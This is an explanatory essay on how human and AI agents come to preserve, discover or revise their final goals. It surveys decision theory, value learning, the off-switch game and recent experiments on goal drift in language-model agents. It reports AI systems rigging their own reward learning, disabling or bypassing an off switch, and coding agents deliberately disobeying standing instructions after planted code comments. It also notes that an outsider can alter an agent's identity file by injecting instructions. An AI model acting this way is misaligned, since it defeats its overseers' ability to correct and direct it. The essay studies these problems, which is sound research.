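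The predictions differ because the cheesecake maximiser has only one goal and nothing else to judge it by, while the curious AI has several preferences, and one of them can count against another, much as Kate's other concerns counted against surgery. Yudkowsky and Soares think that such an agent would eventually settle into a stable set of preferences that it no longer wanted to change. Which preferences it settled on could depend on small details of how it began and the order in which it had particular thoughts. They say that human goals are at least as untidy. A person who drives to the same shop a hundred times may become fond of the drive itself, and people who once did not care about slavery have come to think that it matters.

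### Agents without a fixed utility function

Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to an agent that evaluates everything by a utility function *u*₁. It is less clear what the theorem implies for people, or for AI systems that have no such function written into them.

One response is that a theorist can always find a utility function for an agent. Everitt and colleagues note that, in the standard setting where agents cannot modify themselves, every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility whenever the agent follows the policy. On this approach, Kate's function assigns maximum utility to training as a surgeon until her fourth year and to teaching after that, so she acts optimally throughout and never changes her final goal. But the theorist can write down this function only after finding out what Kate does, so it cannot help predict whether she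 will leave surgery. The theorem is informative only if someone can identify *u*₁ in some other way.

Omohundro gives a reason to expect agents that start without a utility function to acquire one. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel in circles for ever, spending money on each journey without ending up better off, and other agents could exploit it. An agent that can modify itself would want to remove this weakness, and the standard theory implies that an agent with no such weaknesses behaves as if it were maximising a utility function.

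But this agent has to change its preferences to become consistent, and it can do so in three ways. If it reverses its preference for Chicago over Memphis, it ranks Memphis first. If it reverses its preference for Memphis over New York, it ranks New York first, and if it reverses its preference for New York over Chicago, it ranks Chicago first. The theorem does not determine which to choose, because the agent does not yet have a utility function by which to compare the results. So even if Omohundro is right about where such agents end up, they must first revise their final preferences, and goal preservation cannot guide that revision.

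The pressure to become consistent may also be weak. Bostrom makes this point about inconsistent beliefs, which expose an agent to bets that it is certain to lose. An agent that never bets, or does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, loses little by keeping them. *Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017) argues that the core requirements of standard decision theory have an instrumental justification only for agents that want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts, so they are not general requirements of instrumental rationality. If that is correct, an agent without this desire need not become the kind of agent the theorem describes. The argument that every agent will keep its goals would then rest partly on a desire for stability that some agents may lack, and not on rationality alone.

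The theorem gives a strong reason to expect goal preservation in an agent that has a single, well-defined goal, foresees what would happen if that goal changed, and judges the result by its current goal. A maze-running network that heads for the cheese in some layouts and the corner in others does not clearly have such a goal. Neither does a language model that relies on dispositions acquired in training to follow a sentence in its instructions. The theorem therefore does not settle whether agents like these would change their final goals.

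An agent that wants to preserve its goal has to know what the goal is. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they do not know exactly what those values are. An agent that is mistaken about its goal could even delete it while trying to preserve it. If the runner who misjudges why she trains could edit her own desires, she might protect her concern for her health and delete her wish for admiration, which is what actually motivates her to train.

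## Goals held as uncertain and learned from evidence

Engineers can build an agent that starts out unsure what its goal is and looks for evidence, whereas an agent that is certain of its goal has nothing to learn about it. When the unsure agent changes course, it may have discovered the goal it had all along, like the runner who noticed that she had been running for admiration, or it may have changed its goal. The change is a discovery only if there was already a right answer before the agent began to look.

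### A probability for each possible goal

The agent that Dewey (2011) proposed in *Learning what to value* has no single utility function. It gives a probability to each of many possible ones and updates these probabilities as it acts and observes. Let *h* be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations. The agent takes the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(*h* | *a*) [Σ P(*U* | *h*) *U*(*h*)],

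where the outer sum runs over possible histories and the inner one over possible utility functions. P(*h* | *a*) is the probability that *h* comes about if the agent does *a*, and P(*U* | *h*) is the probability, given everything in *h*, that *U* is the right utility function.

A post on the online forum LessWrong, *value learners and wireheading*, illustrates the idea with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich without knowing whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct delivery scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and finding out where the customer is subtracts 0.1. If the drone guesses, its expected score is 0.5. If it finds out first, its expected score is 0.9, because it scores each future by the goal that the evidence in that future supports. If it instead scored every future by its present half-and-half mixture of goals, either destination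 would always score 0.5, and finding out first would only lower that to 0.4.

A value learner judges its actions by goals it does not have yet. The hedonistic chess program did the same, and rewrote its goal to "always satisfied". The value learner cannot do this because its later goals depend on the rule P(*U* | *h*), and its actions can change the history *h* but not the rule.

Because the rule is fixed, one could compute the inner sum in advance and give every history a single score. The agent then behaves exactly like one that maximises an ordinary, unchanging utility function over histories. For the drone, that function amounts to "take the sandwich to wherever the customer is likely to be, given the evidence". The drone can learn that it should fly to the office, but it cannot question whether the customer's location should determine where it flies. It also has a motive to protect the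 rule, for the reasons given in the usual argument for goal preservation.

No real agent could consider every possible history, but shortcuts cause problems, according to the LessWrong post. For example, an agent that looks only three years ahead would want its later self to keep caring about those same three years rather than the three after them.

A more serious difficulty is that the agent's own actions can affect the evidence it learns from. In the post's example, people teach an AI to pick out handwritten 9s by correcting its mistakes. The design is unsafe if the AI would expect to score better by pressing a button that rewrote those people's brains. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) had already worked out conditions under which some agents have a reason to steer their own value learning.

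### Asking the mother or the father

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse the problem using the example of a child who wants to know whether to aim at being a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to do well at, so the child gets a reward of 10 with the banker's goal and 1 with the doctor's goal. Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the child already believes about the parents.

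| What the child believes | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | What asking does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Discovers the answer |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 | Looks like discovery |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Picks the answer |

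When the parents agree, there is a fact about which career the family favours, and either parent will reveal it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *uninfluenceable*. Let *μ* be a possible state of the world, here the pair of answers the parents would give. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule P(*R* | *μ*) links each state of the world to a reward function *R*, and the agent's conclusions are simply estimates of which state it is in:

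P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *μ*) P(*μ* | *h*).

In the independent case, no such rule exists. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the right goal, so the rule would have to link this state of the world to banking. But a child who asks the father in the same state becomes certain that medicine is the right goal, so the rule would have to link the state to medicine instead. The child's choice of parent determines which goal it learns, although the child cannot tell in advance which one that will be.

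That child still cannot push the result towards banking. Armstrong and colleagues call a process *unriggable* if the agent expects to end up with the same average reward function whatever policy it follows. The child expects an even mixture of the two careers whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. If the parents disagree and the child knows what each will say, the process is *riggable*, because the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

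Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds only in a weaker sense: for any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible worlds, that has the same expected reward functions and therefore the same best behaviour. For the child with independent parents, this construction produces peculiar goals. If the parents disagree, the child should care equally about both careers. If both say "banker", the child should care one and a half times as much about banking and want, at half strength, to do badly at medicine. These goals have the right averages, but it would be odd to say that the child discovered them by asking the mother.

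An unriggable process can also go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss determines whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to invert the reward, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of getting the goal "white wins" is one half either way. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent inverts its reward and then loses deliberately.

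Riggable processes are worse, because an agent may accept a sure loss under every goal it is considering. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. A child who knows that the parents disagree still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though a banker and a doctor would both have preferred to avoid the loss. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy accept one.

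Agents trained on a small grid version of the problem lost 0.1 points per step, and the mother's answer counted as correct. An agent that already knew its mother would say "banker" still walked over to ask her, and scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Without an answer, it still gave the banking goal half the weight, so it collected the banker's money and scored 4.9 by its own measure. Under the correct goal, it scored −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9.

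Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to something the agent cannot affect. An agent told to "maximise the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour" has a reason to write the note itself. Changing the goal to "maximise the reward that someone would have written if we had never switched you on" removes that reason, because a forged note is no evidence about what would have happened without the agent. In the grid, agents that used what the mother *would* say avoided all these failures. However, designers have to define terms such as "asking" and "mother" correctly in advance, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

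The rigging child changes a goal by reasoning, but the child's reason, that banking offers easier rewards, has no bearing on whether it is the right career. Schmidtz's student, who chooses philosophy because she expects to come to love it, reasons in a similar way, and the formal definition would count her as rigging too. She has a good defence if there was no prior fact about which subject she ought to love, since she then had nothing to discover or corrupt. The formalism treats all influence over one's goals as a fault, which makes sense for an assistant that should learn what other people want, but less sense for a person deciding what to live for.

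### When uncertainty is a reason to accept correction

A chess program with a mistaken utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has a reason to allow correction. Its goal is to maximise a person's utility, but it does not know how much utility, *U*, a certain action would bring her. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch, or switch itself off, for a utility of 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

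Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, repeats an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If he asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18. The difference of 8 is the expected harm he avoids by letting her say no.

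If the person always decides correctly, waiting beats the better of the two alternatives by

Δ = min{E[*U* | *U* > 0] P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] P(*U* < 0)}.

Waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and it is better than both whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. For waiting to be better, the robot has to treat being switched off as evidence that the action would have been a mistake. If it regarded her decision as a random event, waiting would never be better than both alternatives.

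People do make mistakes, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not offer the child an off switch. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting becomes

Δ = *σ*² E[π′(*U*)] − |*μ*| P(*C*),

where π′(*U*) measures how steeply the person's chance of approving rises with the action's real value, and P(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The toddler's approval hardly depends on whether the car is driving well, so the first term is small. A robot that is certain of *U* has a variance of zero, and it will wait only for someone who never makes a mistake.

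Neth adds that even if Alice never errs, Rob might mishear her. Suppose he is fairly confident that she wants the hotel and puts its value between −10 and 90. Asking is then worth 40.5 and booking immediately is worth 40, so a 2 per cent chance of confusing "yes" with "no" makes asking the worse option. With the earlier range of −40 to 60, asking remained better until the error rate reached about 31 per cent. An agent that keeps learning what someone wants will therefore become less willing to be corrected, unless the corrections also become more reliable.

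Neth also objects that some agents do not value information. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the standard rule. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or that have only imprecise probabilities, can rationally refuse to learn. An agent might also reasonably doubt that it will update properly, since exact updating is computationally intractable.

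Information that only the AI has can also make it stop deferring. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an AI has code for deleting some files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows whether the code is of the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values for both of them:

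| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the user's best response is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the AI runs older code without asking and waits only when the code is newer. So under the best joint plan, the AI sometimes acts without asking even a perfectly rational user. The AI can always defer without loss if the user already has all its relevant information, but giving the user more information that still falls short of this can make the AI defer less.

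Making the robot more uncertain does not by itself solve these problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source, and then decide what to do.

More recent work has refined these conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person has limited rationality, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also requires the robot not to provoke its own shutdown, and treats the switch as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Smitha Milli and others that a robot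 with a good model of what a person wants can serve that person better by sometimes disobeying.

In all of this, Rob is discovering what Alice wants. When she says no, he corrects his estimate, but his final goal of giving her what she wants stays the same. His uncertainty about what she wants would give him no reason to let his designers make him serve someone else.

### When a goal no longer fits the world

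An agent may also learn that the world does not contain the things its goal refers to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) imagines a machine built on classical physics that aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. When the machine adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell which states satisfy its goal.

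De Blanc's solution is to translate the agent's goal from its old model to its new one. If *U* scores the states of the old model, and *φ* maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one, then *U*(*φ*(*s*)) scores each new state *s*. The map can be probabilistic. To find it, a program searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as accurately as possible. The program translates a state, predicts the effect of an action in the other model, translates the result back, and measures the error. It also compares the two models' predictions about what the agent will see.

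He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner ones. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the far right, as most people would expect.

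The same map gives a less obvious result when the agent's original goal is to stand at the second position from the left. In the new corridor, the second position is worth 1 and the third, in the middle, is worth about 0.5. The old goal didn't specify that the middle was half as good, because the old model had no middle position. The translation added that value to the goal, as the runner added to hers when she decided what "doing well" at Boston meant.

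De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for small, finite-state models that share the same sensors and actions, and it matches states by the structure of the models, without considering why the agent wanted anything. An engineer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which do not change, but the agent might then manipulate its inputs instead of the world. Hibbard proposes writing the goal as a specification that the agent matches to structures in its learned model. This makes the translation part of the goal, but the agent still needs a standard for what counts as a match.

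### The value of a closer look

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, ask when an agent should stop to clarify what it values. They model clarification as splitting an option into more specific versions. Suppose Kate values "becoming a teacher" at 10. She suspects that either teaching adults or teaching children would be worth 14 to her and the other 6, but she does not yet know which is which. If she thinks about it before choosing, she can pick the better version and get 14.

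Their theorem generalises this. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values she will give to the two versions, and *q* is the probability of the first version given that she teaches, then

E[max(*u*₁, *u*₂)] > E[*qu*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂],

provided she thinks that the two values might differ. The right-hand side equals her present valuation, because London and Mohseni require that an agent not expect reflection to raise or lower its valuation of an option on average. If reflection has a cost, she should continue while the expected gain from the next step is at least as large.

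Clarifying goals can also remove conflicts. Suppose an arborist and a baker are quarreling over a rare orange. If they find that one wants the seeds and the other wants the rind, both can have everything they wanted. Similarly, someone torn between honesty and compassion may find a version of an option that is both more honest and more compassionate, and then does not have to weigh one against the other.

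The proof assumes that the agent's later valuations are correct. If adults and children were equally rewarding to teach, and the difference between 14 and 6 came only from an error in Kate's reflection, she would pick the version she had overrated and get 10. Her valuations could still satisfy the condition about averages. London and Mohseni's result is therefore strongest for people who are good at telling what they would value. They also restrict it to making existing commitments more precise, and exclude experiences that transform what a person wants. Within that limit, their account is a formal model of specification, which lies between discovery and revision.

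### Rankings of rankings

Standard decision theory leaves little room for changing a final goal. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent whose beliefs change with evidence. The value of most things to that agent depends on those beliefs and on the "intrinsic" utilities of what it ultimately cares about. For example, Kate's utility for surgery can fall because she learns that it is dull, while her intrinsic dislike of dullness does not change.

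Richard Jeffrey showed in *Preference Among Preferences* (1974) that the theory can at least express dissatisfaction with one's preferences. In his version of it, people have preferences between propositions, and "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is itself a proposition. Write *S* for smoking and ≻ for "is preferred to". A reluctant smoker has both

*S* ≻ not-*S* and (not-*S* ≻ *S*) ≻ (*S* ≻ not-*S*).

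A smoker can prefer smoking and also wish she preferred abstaining, without contradiction. Amartya Sen went further in *Rational Fools* (1977), proposing that a person can rank whole orderings of the available actions. One ordering might reflect only her own interests, another her sympathy for other people, and a third what she actually chooses. She can judge the second morally better than the third without acting on that judgment.

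Like Frankfurt's second-order desires, both accounts describe a motive for revision, but they give no rule for moving from the preference a person has to the one she would rather have, and no reason to trust the higher ranking. The smoker might act on the higher preference by visiting a hypnotist, which would change the lower one without any reasoning about the merits of smoking.

In *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Christian List model how an agent's preferences change. Options have properties, and at any time only some of them motivate the agent. *M* is the set of these motivating properties, and *M*(*x*) is the set of those that option *x* has. The agent prefers *x* to *y* exactly when it ranks the bundle *M*(*x*) above *M*(*y*), and this ranking of bundles never changes.

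Suppose that at first only prestige moves Kate, so she prefers surgery. She has always known that surgeons' patients are asleep, but in her fourth year it begins to matter to her that teaching involves conversation. If she ranks conversation above prestige, she now prefers teaching. Her preference has changed even though she has learned no new fact. The model does not explain why conversation started to matter. Reflection, a low mood or an advertisement could have caused the change, but it would be goal revision only if reflection caused it. A sceptic could also argue that Kate's real goal is her ranking of bundles of considerations, which never changed, though that ranking covers considerations that had never moved her.

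Vassend (2021), in *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?*, questions the practice of updating beliefs and leaving utilities alone. Nothing in the formal theory forbids an agent from responding to evidence the other way round, and Vassend argues that nothing else justifies the usual practice either. A small calculation shows how the formal part can work. You think there is an even chance of rain, and carrying an umbrella is worth 6 to you if it rains and −4 if it does not, so its expected value is 1. A forecast then lowers the chance of rain to 20 per cent, and the expected value falls to 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−4) = −2. You could instead have kept the chance at 50 per cent and rescaled your utilities, multiplying those for rain by 0.4 and those for dry weather by 1.6:

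0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × (−6.4) = −2.

The same rescaling works for every option, so your choices would be identical. An observer who saw only the choices could not tell whether you had learned something about the weather or come to care less about getting wet. Distinguishing discovery from revision therefore requires evidence about how the agent reached its new choice, such as whether it would change its mind again if the forecast proved to be a hoax.

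A more ambitious way to turn revision into discovery is to identify desires with beliefs about what is good. Kate would then want to teach exactly as much as she believed teaching to be good, and a change in her final goals would be a change of opinion. The philosopher David Lewis formulated this thesis to attack it. *Desire Expectation Invariance* refutes every version in which things are simply good or not good. It also shows that desires can match expectations of goodness when goodness comes in degrees, provided that the content of a proposition such as "teaching is very good" is not fixed. In that case, when Kate concludes that teaching is better, what she counts as "better" may also have changed, and her discovery would be partly a revision.

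## How a revised goal comes to change behaviour

Suppose Kate concludes that she should give up surgery for teaching, but she keeps applying for surgical posts. She has changed her opinion of her goal but not her operative goal. The revision is complete only once her judgement changes what steers her behaviour.

### Weakness of will

*Akrasia*, or weakness of will, is intentionally acting against one's own better judgement. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody does this, because anyone who really knew which course was better would take it. A modern version holds that if Kate keeps applying for surgical posts, she cannot sincerely think that teaching is better. This rules out akrasia by definition, much as Häggström did when he defined an AI's goal as whatever the AI acts to achieve. In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), Donald Davidson argued that akrasia is possible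 because Kate can judge teaching better in the light of all her reasons without drawing the further, unconditional conclusion that would move her to act.

Richard Holton, in *Intention and Weakness of Will* (1999), uses "weakness of will" to mean giving up a resolution too easily, rather than acting against one's judgement. Suppose Kate resolves to resign on Friday and on Thursday talks herself into one more placement. She may not be acting against her judgement, because she has changed it. But people make resolutions partly to resist changes of mind they expect. If Kate had resolved to withstand her family's disappointment, giving in to it is weakness, but if she learned on Thursday that the teaching job no longer exists, staying is sensible. An observer who saw only that she stayed could not tell which had happened.

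### How much a new intention changes

*Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments to measure how much people's behaviour changes when their intentions change. In each experiment, researchers strengthened one group's intention to do something, such as exercise, and later compared its behaviour with a control group's. Experiments are better evidence here than surveys because people who already exercise tend to say they intend to exercise.

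The treated and control groups differed by 0.66 in intention and 0.36 in behaviour on the usual measure, *d*, which gives the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the control group, but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The change in behaviour was a little over half the size of the change in intention. It was smaller still when people had little control over the behaviour, or when the circumstances favoured habits, as they do for a runner whose alarm goes off at five every morning.

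People can narrow this gap by deciding in advance when and how they will act. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) reviewed 94 tests of plans with the form "if this happens, then I will do that". Kate's might be "If I get home before six on Monday, then I will write to the head of the school". Such plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations, so the average planner did better than about 74 per cent of the people without a plan. A later review of 642 tests (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) found effects of between 0.27 and 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the outcome.

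The usual explanation is that the plan ties the action to a cue, so the person acts when she meets the cue without deliberating again. She makes her new goal effective by setting up something like a habit. An old plan can work against her in the same way, by triggering actions that served a goal she has dropped.

These experiments mostly concern taking something up, whereas research on giving up goals that have become unattainable examines whether people who let go more easily are better off. Riddell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 235 studies of how people adjust their goals in response to difficulties, and found that letting go tends to be associated with less distress, and taking up new goals with better functioning. Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath (2020) combined 31 samples in *Goal Adjustment Capacities and Quality of Life*, and found that quality of life correlated at 0.08 with the ability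 to let go of goals and at 0.19 with the ability to take up new ones. Both correlations are weak, accounting for less than 1 per cent and about 4 per cent of the differences in quality of life between people.

The questionnaires in this research measure two parts of letting go, withdrawing effort and withdrawing commitment. Kate might stop applying for surgical posts and still long for one, or stop caring about surgery and still turn up for her shifts. However, the figures are correlations, and no one has randomly assigned people to give up a career, so they do not establish that letting go makes people happier. They also do not measure how often a decision to let go succeeds. The experimental results are about goals like fitness, which most people pursue at least partly as a means to something else, and a final goal may be harder to change.

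### Binding a later self

A person who does not trust herself to act on her judgement can make the alternative harder to choose, or impossible. *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the philosopher Jon Elster, illustrates such *precommitment* with an example from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast before the Sirens' song can tempt him. Kate, for example, could resign her place at the hospital while she is still sure of her judgement.

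*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a precommitment contract with smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered them an account into which they could deposit their own money for six months, and they would lose it all if a urine test then found nicotine. Only 11 per cent signed up. Yet the smokers who got the offer, including those who refused it, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference persisted in a surprise test six months later. If the difference came entirely from those who signed up, the contract raised their chance of passing by roughly 27 percentage points.

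A smoker who has signed a contract that puts money at stake may still want a cigarette, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but the contract makes him more likely to act on the desire he favours. Precommitment can therefore make behaviour follow a judgement even while the old desire remains.

Binding oneself in this way also resembles goal preservation, because the agent prevents its later self from undoing the decision. That is useful if the later self will be tempted, but harmful if it will be better informed. Kate's resignation would be just as hard to reverse if she had decided on it during a bad week.

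### Three places to keep a goal

A language-model agent can have a goal in its instructions, in notes that it keeps between sessions, or in its trained weights. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, points out that a new instruction changes what the model reads, whereas new weights change the model itself. Anyone can inspect an instruction, compare it with the previous version and restore that version. Notes are also readable, but it is hard to tell how strongly they will affect later decisions. Weights are almost unreadable, so people have to infer what has changed from how the model behaves.

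Some agents keep a description of themselves in a file that the software loads whenever they start. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes two such files in OpenClaw, a popular system for running agents. SOUL.md holds the agent's character, and MEMORY.md holds a compressed history that the agent often writes itself. An agent with permission to write to SOUL.md can change the description of its own character, and an outsider can change it by slipping the agent a suitable instruction. Designers differ over who should have this permission. The identity file in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) ends with an instruction to the agent not to modify it. In *L3M* (2026), each agent gets its own copy of a shared character and may edit the copy freely, but a person decides whether to publish the edits for other agents.

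Tallam argues that such files remove the gap people have between describing themselves a certain way and being that way. A person doesn't become decisive by writing in her diary that she is now decisive, but if software puts the same sentence at the start of everything an agent reads, the agent's next answer may well be more decisive.

A small experiment by Tallam supports this and suggests that the effect is hard to undo. GPT-4.1-mini gave advice on five awkward decisions, such as whether to install a security patch with incomplete information, and a larger model scored how brisk and decisive the advice was. The advice scored 2.0 with a description that called for careful reasoning and 7.0 with one that called for quick, confident answers. Tallam then let an agent with the second description collect notes from conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence, before restoring the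 careful description but leaving the notes in place. The score fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the increase remained.

Tallam interprets this as drift in the agent's identity that persists after its visible cause is gone. A simpler explanation is that the notes recorded that users liked quick answers, and an agent with any self-description might reasonably give users what they like. A group of agents that collected the same notes under the careful description would have distinguished the two explanations, but the experiment had no such group. Under either explanation, editing a goal where it is written down may leave much of its influence intact elsewhere.

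### Drifting away from an instruction

An agent's behaviour can also move away from its stated goal without anyone editing anything. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agents were instructed either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. They then received emails and news articles that promoted the other goal but never directly ordered them to change. The drift score compares an agent under this pressure with one under none. If the agent without pressure puts 80 per cent of its budget into shares that suit the stated goal and the pressured agent puts in 60 per cent, the drift score is 0.2.

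When the instructions simply stated the goal of maximising profits, the four models' drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With the goal of minimising emissions, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that the stated goal was the agent's "one and only goal". Messages that appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which developers train models to be, worked better than blunt demands.

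In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profits as a means to reducing emissions later, and then switch to reducing emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, though it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profits. All the models were worse at selling old shares than at stopping new purchases, so the temporary goal affected their later behaviour mostly through inaction.

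Arike and colleagues tested why the agents drifted from their original goal. Filler text of the same length caused much less drift, so the amount of text after the original instruction does not seem to be the main cause. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense, the agents increasingly produced nonsense too. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. To the extent that this is right, drift is closer to the overtrained rat's lever-pressing than to a change of mind. Yet when asked at the end what its goal was, GPT-4o mini usually attributed to itself a goal that matched its drifted behaviour.

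Newer models resist outside pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models from 2025, and none showed more than minor fluctuations over 30 rounds, apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison. But when they gave the newer models a portfolio and record that GPT-4o mini had already let drift, several continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered across the different versions of the test. Others identified the correct goal and put new money into the right shares, but kept the shares they had inherited. Some of this apparent weakness of will was probably misunderstanding, since GPT-5-mini recovered consistently once it was told explicitly that the budget included shares it already held.

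In another of their experiments, an agent pursued profits for 15 rounds, and then the researchers rewrote its instructions as if its goal had always been to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on maximising profits, but the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before it acts usually switched. So an agent with a record of pursuing one goal can keep pursuing it after its instructions change, and reasoning may help it switch. The researchers could not tell whether the models that failed to switch had overlooked the new instruction or had seen it and followed their own record instead.

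Values learned in training can also override an instruction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. They also planted comments in the code that supported the opposing value. When the instruction was to export users' data without removing their names, and the comments supported privacy, GPT-5 mini went from never disobeying to almost always disobeying. It almost never disobeyed when the instruction was to protect privacy and the comments supported more useful data. When the instruction favoured speed over security, it disobeyed in every run by the ninth task. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception and drifted away from privacy under pressure from the comments.

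Another model checked the agents' messages for signs that they had broken the instruction on purpose. By the ninth task, it found explicit plans to do so in all of GPT-5 mini's runs in the speed and security test. The agent dropped the instruction in response to an apparent reason, such as a security warning, rather than just copying a pattern. A good employee might do the same, but the researchers had made the warnings up, and anyone able to add a comment to the code could exploit the same weakness.

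The software that runs a model can also change which values it acts on. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict, such as loyalty and fairness, and scored what the agents did rather than what they said. In the simplest software, models from different companies had similar priorities. Running them in other software, such as OpenClaw or Claude Code, changed those priorities by varying amounts, and adding short files of written guidance, called skills, changed them more. The operative goals that such a test measures therefore depend on both the model and its software, and a developer can alter them by swapping the software, without changing the model's weights and without any reasoning by the agent.

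### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) describes an experiment in which six models, all released in 2024 or 2025, could edit their own instructions. Each model started with an empty set of instructions. It could draft new ones, hold test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and then either adopt the draft or declare that it had finished. In some runs the model was told to make itself better or happier, by its own definition, and in others it was free to do as it liked. There were 54 runs, most limited to 20 rounds.

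Whether a model stopped depended more on the model than on its instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in all their runs, usually within three or four rounds, and Opus discarded 72 per cent of its drafts. GPT-4o discarded under 4 per cent and stopped in one run out of nine. Stroganov let another GPT-4o run continue to the 101st version, and it still had not finished. At one point its output described a "remarkable evolution", although it had kept the same eight-section structure and replaced words such as "Enhanced" with words such as "Unbounded" in both the section labels and the text.

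When told to make itself happier, Gemini 3 Pro adopted a series of characters and found a fault in each. It stopped being the Weaver because a tapestry is dead and does not grow. It became the Gardener, then dropped that too because a gardener is burdened with responsibility. In one run it adopted some version of the Gardener and later returned to it three times. It had a reason for each change, but the changes led it in a circle, as inconsistent preferences do to Omohundro's traveller.

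Stroganov also checked whether the edits made any difference. For a sample of edits from the self-improvement runs, each model answered a test question under the old instructions and under the new ones. The same model then judged the two answers without knowing which was which, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

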